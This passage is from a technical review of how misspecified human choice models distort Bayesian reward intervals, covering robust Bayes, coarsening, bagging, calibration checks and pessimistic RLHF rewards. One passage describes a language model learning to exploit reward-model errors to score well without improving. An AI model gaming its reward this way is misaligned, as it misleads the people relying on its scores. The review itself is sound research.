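In the rating model, c = 1. If every rating is 0.5 too high, the divergence is 0.5²/2 = 0.125, and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.25. The estimate can therefore be off by at most 0.5, and it is off by exactly that much. Although the bound holds, this same bias left 90% intervals with almost no coverage after 100 ratings. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the error in the reward requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

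Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks. In one of the paper's examples, going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

The bound can also be loose. For a person who discounts too steeply, the paper derives an upper limit on the divergence that is proportional to the error in the discount factor. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the limit is 500, which is too large to be useful. The simulations were more encouraging. In three gridworlds, with simulated people who were myopic or underestimated how often they would slip, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

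The researchers also collected behaviour from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the pad's horizontal position, which the researchers had set. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players, then tested a series of choice models that ranged from near-optimal play to that policy. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model got closer to the trained policy, and there was no sign that a small modelling error caused a large reward error.

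This is some of the only evidence based on real human behaviour, but it has important limits. It concerns point estimates, so it can't show whether an interval would have contained the pad's position. The analysis also assumes that the data identify the reward. Pooling the players hides differences between them, and the imitated policy may not match how any one of them plays. The models were improved by mixing in more and more of the correct answer, which a psychologist improving a model doesn't have. Her model could become more accurate on average while getting worse at the choices that determine the reward.

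### When a wrong model still ranks behaviour correctly

A system that only needs to choose good actions can tolerate some errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the choice model lead only to reward errors that such a system can tolerate, given unlimited data.

If the inference assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies whenever the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one. Her mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as she takes every action with nonzero probability. A myopic person fails the first condition wherever she usually takes the nearer, smaller reward.

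A stricter requirement is that the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. The Boltzmann-rational model meets this requirement only if nothing except β is wrong. Even then, the intervals can miss the true values, because a wrong β rescales every inferred value. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour meets the requirement only if it contains no errors. None of the standard models guarantees even the right optimal policies if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong.

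That analysis only checks whether a reward is equivalent to the true one, so it can't distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead uses a distance between rewards. The distance ignores differences that don't affect how a reward ranks policies, and it rescales all rewards to the same size. It is 0 if two rewards rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

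By this measure, inference is very sensitive to errors in the choice model. If a person's behaviour differs even slightly from the model, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1. For example, suppose a person is nearly indifferent between two options. With β = 1, someone with θ = 0.02 picks A 50.5% of the time and someone with θ = −0.02 picks it 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point in the choice probabilities reverses the inferred preference.

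Even a tiny error in the discount factor also makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. A reward can contain a shaping term, like the one for entering and leaving the kitchen, that cancels out at one discount factor but not at another. If the term is worth 1,000, a discount error of 0.01 leaves 10 uncancelled for each step that ends in the kitchen, which can outweigh everything else the person cares about.

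These results seem to conflict with the linear bound of Hong and colleagues because the two papers measure different things. For the nearly indifferent person, the squared distance between the two rewards is only 0.0016, so Hong and colleagues would count the reversal as a tiny error. Conversely, doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but produces a large squared distance. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance for both reasons. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which excludes the shaping terms that cause the problem with discount factors.

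For an interval around θ, the squared distance is the more relevant of the two measures because the interval is an estimate of how large θ is. An interval from −0.1 to 0.1 correctly describes someone who hardly cares, even if its centre has the wrong sign. The prior also makes a shaping term of 1,000 very improbable. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards could remove some of their counterexamples, but the prior gives this protection only if it allows the true reward.

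### Options the person never saw

A choice model can be wrong about what a person was choosing between. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging.

If the robot assumes β = 1 and starts with even odds on whether she values the flashy pack 1 more or 1 less than the cheap one, five purchases of the flashy pack raise the odds that she values it more to 148 to 1. But she never compared the packs, so her purchases contain no information about which she prefers.

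Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated gridworlds containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route she had considered, and the robot computed two posteriors, one using her actual set of options and one using a wrong set. The researchers compared the entropy of the two posteriors, which measures how spread out each one is, and calculated how much reward the robot lost by acting on the posterior from the wrong set.

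When the robot knew of only some of the options the person had considered, and these included the best one, its posterior was usually too narrow. When it assumed that she had considered extra options, its posterior was usually too wide. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, and some mistakes helped. The paper proves that the average loss is zero if the person would choose the same route from the set she considered and the set the robot assumed, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped.

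Losses were highest when the person's set of options and the robot's each contained routes missing from the other, and the person hadn't considered the best route. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 for the next worst case, and one loss reached 24.7. In one example, the person chose the better of two bad routes, but every other route in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava. The robot inferred that she wanted long routes with plenty of lava, when she wanted the opposite. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people considered a large set of options, which makes such mistakes less likely.

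A realistic bias can also produce a large error. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the reward allowed her to stay away from the goal and avoid the lava. The robot's posterior was both too wide and badly wrong, and acting on it lost 0.67. A wider posterior doesn't guarantee better coverage if it also moves away from the truth.

### Learning the biases from behaviour

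One response is to infer the biases and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate them, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. They call the process that turns a reward into behaviour a planner, and show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

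Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Three very simple explanations fit any behaviour:

- The person values nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person values each action she takes for its own sake and plans perfectly.
- The person hates each action she takes and always picks the worst one available.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. In any reasonable programming language, these explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of someone's values and biases is probably much longer, because it has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what that person will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue qualitatively that the realistic account is longer, but they don't prove it.

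They also show that a realistic account of a person is about as simple as its opposite, in which she has the negative of her real values and pursues them in reverse. Under the Boltzmann rule, for example, a person with θ = 1 and β = 2 makes the same choices as a person with θ = −1 and β = −2. If an engineer initially gives the second explanation odds of 1 to 1,000, the odds are unchanged after a million choices.

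Assuming that β is positive removes this ambiguity, and few people would object to it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as a mistake and no observation can establish them. The right assumption is less obvious when someone turns down a favourable bet. She may be overweighting the possible loss by mistake, or she may really mind losing that much. Her choices can be the same either way, and then a posterior over both rewards and biases will keep the odds that the engineer's prior gave the two explanations.

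### Pooling people who differ

Systems that learn from ratings of language model answers usually combine many people's comparisons. The standard way to model these choices is Bradley–Terry, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. This is the same as the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β = 1.

Suppose half the comparisons come from careful judges with β = 2 and half from careless ones with β = 0.5. If one answer is better by 1, the judges pick it 75% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model infers a difference of 1.11. If it is better by 3, they pick it 91% of the time, and the model infers 2.28. The first estimate is too large and the second too small, whereas a single wrong β would have preserved the ratio between the two differences.

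*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) tested how differences in judges' reliability affect confidence intervals, using 500 simulated datasets for each setting. A model that estimated each judge's reliability gave 95% intervals with coverage close to 95% throughout. The standard model's coverage was too low and fell further as the number of comparisons grew, because its intervals narrowed while its bias remained. Its intervals were also wider than the other model's, so their width did not show that coverage was too low.

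People can also disagree because of something the system doesn't record. Suppose 70% of users prefer a recipe with nuts by 2 points, while the other 30% are allergic and prefer the nut-free version by 10. On average, the nut-free recipe is better by 1.6 points. But with β = 1, users would choose the nut recipe in about 62% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks it first. More comparisons would narrow the interval without correcting the ranking.

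*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof of this effect. If preferences depend on a hidden context and the compared pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank answers by how often they win on average (the Borda count), not by their average value. The paper's experiments instead drew most candidate answers from the model's predictions, and the ranking differed even from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that valid guarantees for learned rewards must allow for both dependent comparisons and a wrong choice model.

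Adding demonstrators doesn't necessarily improve reward inference. Kim and colleagues simulated a grid with 20 shortcuts and up to 20 demonstrators, each of whom knew only one shortcut. They scored each inferred reward by how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under that reward. With a standard noisy-rational method, the shortfall was 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with 20. With their own method, which replaces the choice model with a limit on each demonstrator's mistakes, it fell from 0.389 to 0.043.

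They saw a similar pattern when they trained a small language model on demonstrations of arithmetic with five software tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The noisy-rational method scored the correct response above a nearly correct one only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from a reward that ignored the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues' method scored the correct response higher 70% of the time.

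### How accurate does the choice model have to be?

On an optimistic reading, better models of people usually produce more accurate reward estimates. Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model of a bias often works better than the standard assumption, and in the Lunar Lander study the reward error shrank as the model improved. Skalse and Abate's pessimistic results and the first theorem of Hong and colleagues concern the worst case, which may be rare. The optimistic reading seems fair for a system that needs only a reasonable best guess.

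It doesn't carry over to intervals, which few of these studies tested. Only the judge-ranking paper counted how often intervals contained the true value, and those were confidence intervals for simulated comparisons. Chan and colleagues scored whole posteriors, and Freedman and colleagues measured their spread, but neither reported coverage. Hong and colleagues evaluated single inferred rewards, as did Kim and colleagues. Skalse and Abate, like Armstrong and Mindermann, analysed which rewards fit a person's complete behaviour, which leaves no sampling uncertainty.

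A choice model has to be more accurate to give reliable intervals than to give a good best guess, because intervals narrow as data accumulate. In the rating model, a 90% interval from 100 ratings keeps its coverage above about 85% only if the bias is below 0.05, which corresponds to a divergence of about 0.001. With 10,000 ratings, the divergence has to be a hundred times smaller.

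## Can robust Bayesian methods repair the intervals?

Robust Bayesian methods can repair many intervals that are wrong because of the prior. They can also widen intervals that are too narrow because people's errors are larger than the choice model assumes. They can allow for a bias in people's behaviour only if the engineer knows roughly how large it might be, and the engineer often can't tell this from the behaviour.

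### Sets of priors

An engineer who doubts her prior can replace it with a set of priors and report only what all of them support. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied sets of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

Here π₀ is the engineer's prior, ε is the amount of error she thinks possible in it, and q is the contamination, which can be any distribution in the broadest version. With π₀ = N(0, 1) and ε = 0.1, the set contains every population in which the values of 90% of people follow N(0, 1) and the other 10% can have any values.

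Each prior in the set gives its own posterior, and so its own probability that θ lies in the usual 90% interval. The lowest of these probabilities is the one the engineer can guarantee. A contaminating group lowers the probability most when all its members have the same θ, outside the interval, at the value that makes the observed rating most likely. Let L be the likelihood of the rating at that value, and let m(y) be the overall probability density of the rating under π₀. The original prior then contributes (1 − ε)m(y) to the density of the rating, 90% of it from inside the interval, and the contamination contributes εL, all from outside. So

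guaranteed probability = 0.9(1 − ε)m(y) / [(1 − ε)m(y) + εL]

Al-Labadi and Evans give an equivalent formula in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) and credit it to Peter Huber's 1973 work.

If the rating is 0, the interval is ±1.163. The likelihood L just outside it is 0.203 and m(0) is 0.282, so the guaranteed probability is 83%. If the rating is 3, the interval runs from 0.34 to 2.66 and excludes the rating. The worst contamination is then a group with θ = 3, which gives L = 0.399, while m(3) is 0.030, so the guaranteed probability falls to 36%.

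Counting people confirms the second figure. Suppose 10% of the population has θ = 3 and everyone else follows N(0, 1). About 60% of the people who give a rating close to 3 come from the small group, and the interval misses θ for all of them. It contains θ for 90% of the other 40%, or 36% of everyone who gives such a rating.

The rating widens the range of probabilities across the set of priors. Before the rating, the priors assign the interval from 0.34 to 2.66 a probability between 33% and 43%. Afterwards, the probabilities range from 36% to 96%. Statisticians call this widening dilation. Al-Labadi and Evans show that the kind of inference they study is robust when the data are unsurprising under the prior, but can lose that robustness when the data and prior conflict.

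The engineer can widen the interval until every prior in the set gives it a probability of at least 90%. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) calls the result a robust credible region. After a rating of 0, the shortest such region is ±1.40, about 20% wider than the standard interval. After a rating of 3, it runs from 0.30 to 5.53, more than twice the standard width. These regions raise coverage at θ = 3 from 25% to 94%, and their average coverage is at least 90% in every population in the set.

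Choosing the interval differently also helps. Al-Labadi and Evans recommend keeping the values that make the data most probable, which in this example are those closest to the rating. After a rating of 3, that interval runs from 0.59 to 5.41. It has the same 90% probability under the original prior, but its guaranteed probability is 83% instead of 36%. Al-Labadi and Evans prove that, among all regions with the same posterior probability, this choice minimises the disagreement between the priors in the set.

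The guarantee depends on which populations the engineer allows. Berger and Berliner also considered contaminations that are symmetric with a single peak. If the peak must be at 0, the guarantee for the standard interval after a rating of 3 rises from 36% to 76%, but the set of allowed populations no longer includes any with a separate group of people at θ = 3. Even with unrestricted contamination, the set can exclude plausible populations. It contains N(0, 2²) only if ε is at least 0.5. It does not contain N(2, 1) for any ε below 1, because that population has far fewer people with strongly negative values than even a small share of the original prior would supply.

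Giacomini and colleagues describe other sets of priors, such as bell curves with a range of variances, or all priors within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of a benchmark. In each case, the engineer must decide how wrong her prior could be, and the guarantee assumes the choice model is right.

### Reporting everything the data allow

Sets of priors are especially useful for partially identified rewards, where the prior still matters no matter how much data is collected. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) divide the prior into a part that data can revise and a part that data can't. They keep a single prior for the first part and allow every possible prior for the second.

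In the example with two routes, the revisable part is the sum of the laptop weight θ₁ and the weight θ₂ on distance from the person, and the unrevisable part is how that sum divides between them. If both weights are limited to between −3 and 3 and unlimited ratings show that the sum is 2, the robust region for θ₁ is the whole identified set, from −1 to 3. A standard 90% interval, with bell-curve priors cut off at −3 and 3, runs only from −0.15 to 2.15. The standard interval always misses the person with θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −1, but the robust region includes them at its upper edge.

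With finite data, the region also has to allow for uncertainty about the sum. If 100 ratings give the sum a posterior of N(2, 0.1²), the lowest possible value of θ₁ is the sum minus 3, which has a posterior of N(−1, 0.1²). 90% of that posterior lies above −1.13, so the 90% robust region extends down to −1.13, while its upper end stays at 3. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, under suitable conditions and if the identified set has no gaps, such regions contain the entire set at the stated rate in large samples.

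They also propose a measure of how much of an interval's apparent precision comes from the unrevisable prior. It is one minus the ratio of the standard interval's width to the robust region's. With unlimited ratings in the example, this share is 43%, but it varies a lot between problems. In their own study of monetary policy, all the 90% robust regions contained zero, so the data and assumptions alone didn't establish the direction of any effect. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*, a 2026 paper on oil markets, found robust intervals similar to the standard ones for the effects of an oil supply shock, because its assumptions left little undetermined.

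For rewards learned from demonstrations, the robust region can be too wide to be useful. Because of potential shaping, behaviour in one environment doesn't limit the reward for a single action in a single state, so the region is every real number unless the engineer sets limits. She can get a useful interval by estimating a quantity that the behaviour determines, such as the sum of the two weights.

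A robot may still have to act when the region is wide. Suppose it can keep the coffee one unit farther from the laptop at a penalty of 0.5, so the net benefit is θ₁ − 0.5, and θ₁ could be anything from −1 to 3. The standard posterior has a mean of 1, so a robot that maximises expected reward makes the change. A robot that avoids the worst outcome doesn't, because the change could lower the reward by 1.5. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) develops a rule based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible decision. Under that rule the robot makes the change, because its regret could reach 1.5 if it does and 2.5 if it doesn't.

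### Giving the data less weight

If the choice model is wrong, the likelihood itself is the problem. A common response is to raise it to a power η between 0 and 1:

p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r)^η × p(r)

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. In the rating model, η = 0.05 makes 100 ratings count as five.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows why giving the likelihood less weight, by raising it to a power below 1, can help. In one of the paper's experiments, half the data points scatter randomly around a flat line and the other half lie exactly on it. The model wrongly assumes that all points are equally noisy. Given 100 points and a choice of polynomials up to degree 50, the standard posterior overfits and predicts badly. The paper's method, SafeBayes, chooses the power by testing how well the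 posterior from earlier points predicts the next one. It chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted very well.

The table shows whether a lower power restores the intervals' coverage. It uses the earlier example of 100 ratings that may all be too high by the same amount, with θ drawn from the prior.

| Power | Half-width of the 90% interval | Coverage with no bias | Coverage with a bias of 0.5 | Coverage with a bias of 1 |
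|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 90% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 99.8% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | over 99.9% | 91% | 19% |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 80% |

A power of 0.05 works well on average if the bias is 0.5. It is far too high if the bias is 1, and it makes the interval four times as wide as necessary if there is no bias. No procedure can determine the bias from the ratings alone, so choosing the right power requires other information, such as how people behave when the experimenter knows their reward.

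The 91% is also an average over people whose coverage differs widely. Giving the data less weight strengthens the prior's pull towards 0. For someone with θ = 2, this pull offsets most of the upward bias, and the interval almost always contains the true value. For someone with θ = −2, the pull and the bias both push the estimate upwards, and coverage is only 17%.

A fixed power also only delays the problem. With 1,000 ratings, a power of 0.05 leaves the equivalent of 50, and coverage is close to zero again. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive a power that falls as data accumulate. They assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that would fit the model. Instead of conditioning on the exact observations, they condition on the ideal data having been close to them. When they measure closeness by relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler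 divergence), the resulting coarsened posterior is approximately a power posterior in which n observations count as

αₙ = 1/(1/n + 1/α)

The data never count for more than α observations, however large n becomes, so the posterior never narrows to a point. The engineer sets 1/α to the average divergence she expects the corruption to cause.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this by testing the hypothesis that two outcomes are equally likely. They allow for corruption that shifts the observed frequency of an outcome by about 2 percentage points, which gives α = 1,250. If the hypothesis is true but corruption shifts the frequency to 51%, the standard posterior eventually rejects it with near certainty, while the coarsened posterior still gives it a probability of about 96% with unlimited data. If the frequency is 56%, well beyond the allowance, the coarsened posterior also rejects the hypothesis.

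A bias of 0.5 in the ratings has a divergence of 0.125, which gives α = 8. Coverage is then 80% after 100 ratings and 83% with unlimited ratings. It falls short of 90% because the method isn't designed to achieve a particular coverage. In the rating model, setting α = 8 has exactly the same effect as adding a single unknown error, with mean 0 and variance 1/8, to all the person's ratings. A bias of 0.5 is larger than is typical for such an error.

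Miller and Dunson recommend modeling the corruption when that is easy, and offer coarsening for cases where it is impractical. They note that coarsening's main disadvantage is that the posterior can be wider than necessary if the corruption is smaller than expected. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) connects coarsening to a method that gives individual observations different weights. Reweighting suits occasional lapses better than a bias present in every rating, because such a bias doesn't make any single rating stand out.

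### Choosing the power by coverage

Other methods choose the power to make coverage correct. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) describes one called general posterior calibration. Credible regions widen as the power falls, so the method resamples the data to estimate coverage at different powers and looks for one that gives the nominal level.

If a person's rating errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the choice model assumes 1, the right power is 1/4, which doubles the width of the intervals. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested several methods for choosing the power and found that general posterior calibration tended to give the best coverage. In some examples every method worked well, and in others the model was too wrong for any power to fix.

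A single power also can't correct several intervals by different amounts. Suppose someone rates laptop distances as reliably as the model assumes, but her errors about distances from herself are twice as large as it assumes. With a power of 1, the interval for distance from herself is half as wide as it should be. Lowering the power to 1/4 corrects that interval but makes the one for laptop distance twice as wide as necessary. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a model of related counts. In one setting with 500 observations, 95% intervals from a calibrated power had coverage of 94.0% and 95.4% for two parameters, but 88.8% for the parameter describing how the counts interact.

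### Sandwich-corrected and bagged posteriors

An engineer can use the sandwich covariance instead of a single power. It describes how much an estimate varies when the model is wrong. In *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, Hoff and Wakefield (2018) replace the likelihood of the raw data with an approximate likelihood for the estimate, based on that covariance. They also treat the covariance as uncertain, since it is hard to estimate from a small sample.

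One test of robust Bayesian methods used a regression in which the errors grew with the predictor but the model assumed they stayed the same size. With 500 observations, 95% intervals from the uncorrected posterior contained the true slope only 68% of the time. Sandwich posteriors raised this to about 94%. With ten observations, plugging in the estimated covariance gave coverage of 65% to 69%. Averaging over uncertainty in the covariance gave 87%, or 95% when the prior for the slope was also accurate.

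Bagging makes a similar correction without a formula for the covariance. The engineer draws many new datasets from the original one, sampling with replacement, and computes a posterior for each. The bagged posterior is the average of these posteriors. Its variance is the usual posterior variance plus the variance of the estimates between datasets. When rating errors are twice as large as the model assumes, the first variance is about 0.01 after 100 ratings and the second is about 0.04. The bagged variance is therefore 0.05, and coverage is 93%. If the choice model is right, both variances are 0.01 and coverage is 98%. Drawing larger datasets, with 125 ratings each in the first case and 200 in the second, removes the excess width.

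Bagging requires many posteriors, which is slow if each needs a long Monte Carlo run. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) uses fast variational approximations instead. The usual approximation treats the parameters as independent, so it loses correlations like those that determine the uncertainty in a route's total reward. Fan and colleagues prove that, in large samples, bagging recovers the correlations and the resulting credible sets are not overconfident. In an example with two correlated means, 30 resampled datasets and a simple rescaling of the variances were enough to match the full posterior closely, even with only 50 observations. In their experiments, as few as five resampled datasets were often enough.

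All these guarantees concern the pseudo-true value. Hoff and Wakefield's example works because the pseudo-true slope is the slope they want to know. In the biased-ratings example, every resampled dataset contains the same bias of 0.5, so bagging raises coverage of θ only from 0.04% to 0.4%. General posterior calibration would leave the power close to 1, because the standard intervals already cover θ + 0.5 at the right rate. SafeBayes would probably not lower the power much either, since the model predicts new ratings well.

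### Putting a limit on the bias

Reporting the whole range that the data allow can also work when the choice model is wrong, if the engineer can bound the bias. Suppose she knows that a person's ratings are at most 0.5 too high or too low on average. She can estimate only the sum of θ and the bias from the ratings, so θ can be anything within 0.5 of that sum. After 100 ratings, the uncertainty about the sum adds another 0.16, so the robust region extends 0.66 on either side of the estimate.

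This is almost exactly the width that a power of 0.05 gives, but the coverage is much more even. If the bias really is 0.5, the region contains θ 96% of the time for someone with θ = 0 and 93% of the time for someone with θ = −2, compared with 17% using the power. The method keeps the full weight of the ratings, so it doesn't increase the prior's influence. With more ratings, the region narrows towards ±0.5 but no further.

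The region is reliable only if the assumed limit on the bias is at least as large as the bias itself. If the bias is 1, which is above the current limit, the region almost never contains θ after 100 ratings. Raising the limit to 1 would fix this, but the region would then extend 1.16 on either side of its centre. The set of rewards that Kim and colleagues report depends on a similar judgement about each demonstrator's mistakes.

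### Bayesian brittleness

The engineer may need such a limit even if her model is extremely close to the truth. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan prove that, for a wide class of problems, two models can be arbitrarily close and still lead to almost opposite conclusions from the same data, if the data are precise enough. A similar result holds for priors that agree on any finite number of features but are otherwise unrestricted.

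This can happen in the rating model. Suppose someone gives a rating of 2.137, recorded to the nearest millionth. The standard posterior has a mean of about 1.07. Another choice model is identical to the first except that people with θ above −4 never give a rating in the millionth-wide range around 2.137. For any θ, the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most one in a million. But under the second model, only someone with θ below −4 could have given this rating, so the posterior puts all its probability on a strong preference for B.

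The usual reply, as with the dial example for Hong and colleagues' worst-case theorem, is that someone would have to design the second model around that exact rating. The theorem is about the worst nearby model and shows little about how a typical small error would affect the posterior.

One mathematical reply is that the brittleness result depends on which models count as close. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that small changes in the prior or the log-likelihood cause only small changes in the posterior, and explains why this doesn't contradict brittleness. In the rating example, the two models give almost the same probability to every event, but the difference between their log-likelihoods for the observed rating is infinite for most values of θ.

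Coarsening is a practical remedy. If the engineer conditions only on the rating being between 2.1 and 2.2, the missing millionth barely changes the posterior. Miller and Dunson point out that small changes in the distribution of the data produce only small changes in the coarsened posterior. Simple choice data can be less vulnerable too. If a person makes 100 independent choices between A and B, and neither option is very unlikely, changing the probabilities by a millionth can barely change the posterior. Reversing the conclusion takes a rule about the exact sequence of 100 choices.

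Bayesian inference can still be useful for rewards despite its brittleness, but a choice model that predicts behaviour almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that the posterior is almost right. An engineer also needs a reason to think that the model's remaining errors don't resemble the effects of a different reward.

### Pessimistic rewards

Some systems use uncertainty about rewards to choose more cautiously, without trying to repair the intervals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's comparisons how to score answers, and a language model then trains to get high scores. The language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, producing answers that score well but aren't better. A pessimistic method lowers an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it.

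Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for this. They imagine an adversary who can replace the reward distribution with a worse one, but pays a penalty proportional to its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. The resulting score is

r̃ = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

where τ sets the size of the penalty and E is the average over the reward distribution. If that distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the score is μ − σ²/(2τ). A large τ gives roughly the mean, and a τ near zero gives the worst reward that the distribution considers possible. Researchers had previously used both extremes, as well as the mean minus a multiple of the variance, as separate rules for combining several reward models.

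Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, so the mean is 0.6. The exact formula gives a pessimistic score of −0.23 when τ = 0.5 and −0.84 when τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the bell-curve formula gives −2.96, far below the lowest model score. Hahami and colleagues warn about this error at small τ, but still recommend the bell-curve version as a default when there are only a few reward models, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score.

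Pessimism is a choice about how to act, and Bayes' rule doesn't require it. A different derivation in the same paper averages over the uncertainty in a standard Bayesian account of planning. This reverses the sign and gives μ + σ²/(2τ), so an uncertain answer scores higher than its mean. Hahami and colleagues prefer the pessimistic version because they want to prevent the language model from exploiting errors.

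They acknowledge that the correction is only as good as the uncertainty estimate. Standard training records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label, which they say makes the reward model less well calibrated. They suggest asking people how confident they are and training with a score that rewards accurate probabilities. They also cite earlier work showing that reward models trained in similar ways can share failures, so agreement among such models isn't strong evidence that the models are right.

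For the same reason, pessimism does little to correct a bias that the choice model omits. After 100 ratings that are all 0.5 too high, the posterior variance is about 0.01. With τ = 0.5, the pessimistic formula lowers the estimated reward by only 0.01, leaving almost all of the error.

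## Do held-out human choices test the reward intervals?

Held-out human choices only partly test the reward intervals. An engineer can fit a model to some of a person's choices, predict the rest, and compare the predictions with what the person did. Because the choices are real, this comparison can expose a bad choice model, which simulation-based calibration and other tests on prior-drawn truths can't do. But a wrong choice model and a wrong reward can together give the right choice probabilities, so the predictions can be accurate while the intervals miss the true reward.

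### Comparing predicted and real behaviour

Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, treat checking a model as a separate step from fitting it. In one such check, the posterior predictive check, the engineer draws a reward from the posterior, uses the choice model to simulate new choices from it, and computes a summary of those choices. She repeats this many times and sees whether the same summary of the person's real choices is typical of the simulated values.

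Whether held-out choices test the reward intervals depends on how the choices are summarized. Suppose a person chooses between A and B 100 times and picks A 73 times. The number of switches between A and B is a more informative summary than the number of A choices, because the model already sets the reward gap to match the number of A choices. The Boltzmann-rational model treats her choices as independent, so it predicts about 39 switches, give or take 7. If she switched only 15 times, she was probably repeating herself out of habit. In that case, her 100 choices contain less information than the model assumes, so the reward interval is too narrow.

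A third option, C, gives another check. Suppose she picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, and the engineer has enough data to know both figures precisely. The Boltzmann-rational model then predicts that she picks A over C 88% of the time, whatever β is. If she does so in only 75 of 100 choices, that is about four standard deviations below the prediction, and changing β cannot make the model fit.

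A model passes checks like these more easily on the choices it was fitted to, so researchers keep some choices out of the fit and measure calibration on those. Of the held-out choices that the model predicted with 70% probability, about 70% should go the predicted way. Calibration of predicted choices can be perfect even when the reward intervals have poor coverage.

### A wrong β that predicts perfectly

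In the earlier example of a wrong β, a person values A over B by 1 and picks A 73% of the time. After 100 choices, an engineer who assumes β = 2 instead of 1 infers a gap of 0.5, with a 90% interval of about 0.31 to 0.69.

Held-out choices can't reveal the error. The ends of the interval correspond to picking A 65% and 80% of the time, and the real figure is well inside that range. If she makes another 10,000 choices, she will pick A about 7,300 times, as the model predicts. An engineer who correctly assumed β = 1 would make the same prediction from an interval about twice as wide, which contains the true gap. The choice probabilities depend only on β times the gap, so more choices between A and B can't show which engineer is right.

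For ranking the two options, the mistake is harmless, since the gap is positive either way.

The mistake matters when a system weighs the reward against a cost in fixed units. Suppose a robot can fetch A instead of B at a cost the engineer has set at 0.8. Fetching A would give the person a net gain of 0.2, but the robot estimates a net loss of 0.3. Its whole interval for the reward difference is below 0.8, so it is confidently wrong. If the robot had inferred the cost from the same person's choices, with the same wrong β, it would have halved both the reward difference and the cost, and made the right decision.

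Adding up rewards across people can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one person prefers A by 1 with β = 2 and picks it 88% of the time, while another prefers B by 1.5 with β = 1 and picks it 82% of the time. B is then better for the pair by 0.5. An engineer who assumes β = 1 for both infers gaps of 2 and 1.5 and wrongly concludes that A is better by 0.5, even though the model matches both people's choice rates.

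### Measuring calibration in reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of attaching uncertainty to the reward models that score language models' answers. It covers four methods:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks that all read the output of one frozen language model.
- An ensemble of eight versions of the language model, each with its own small set of trained adjustments.
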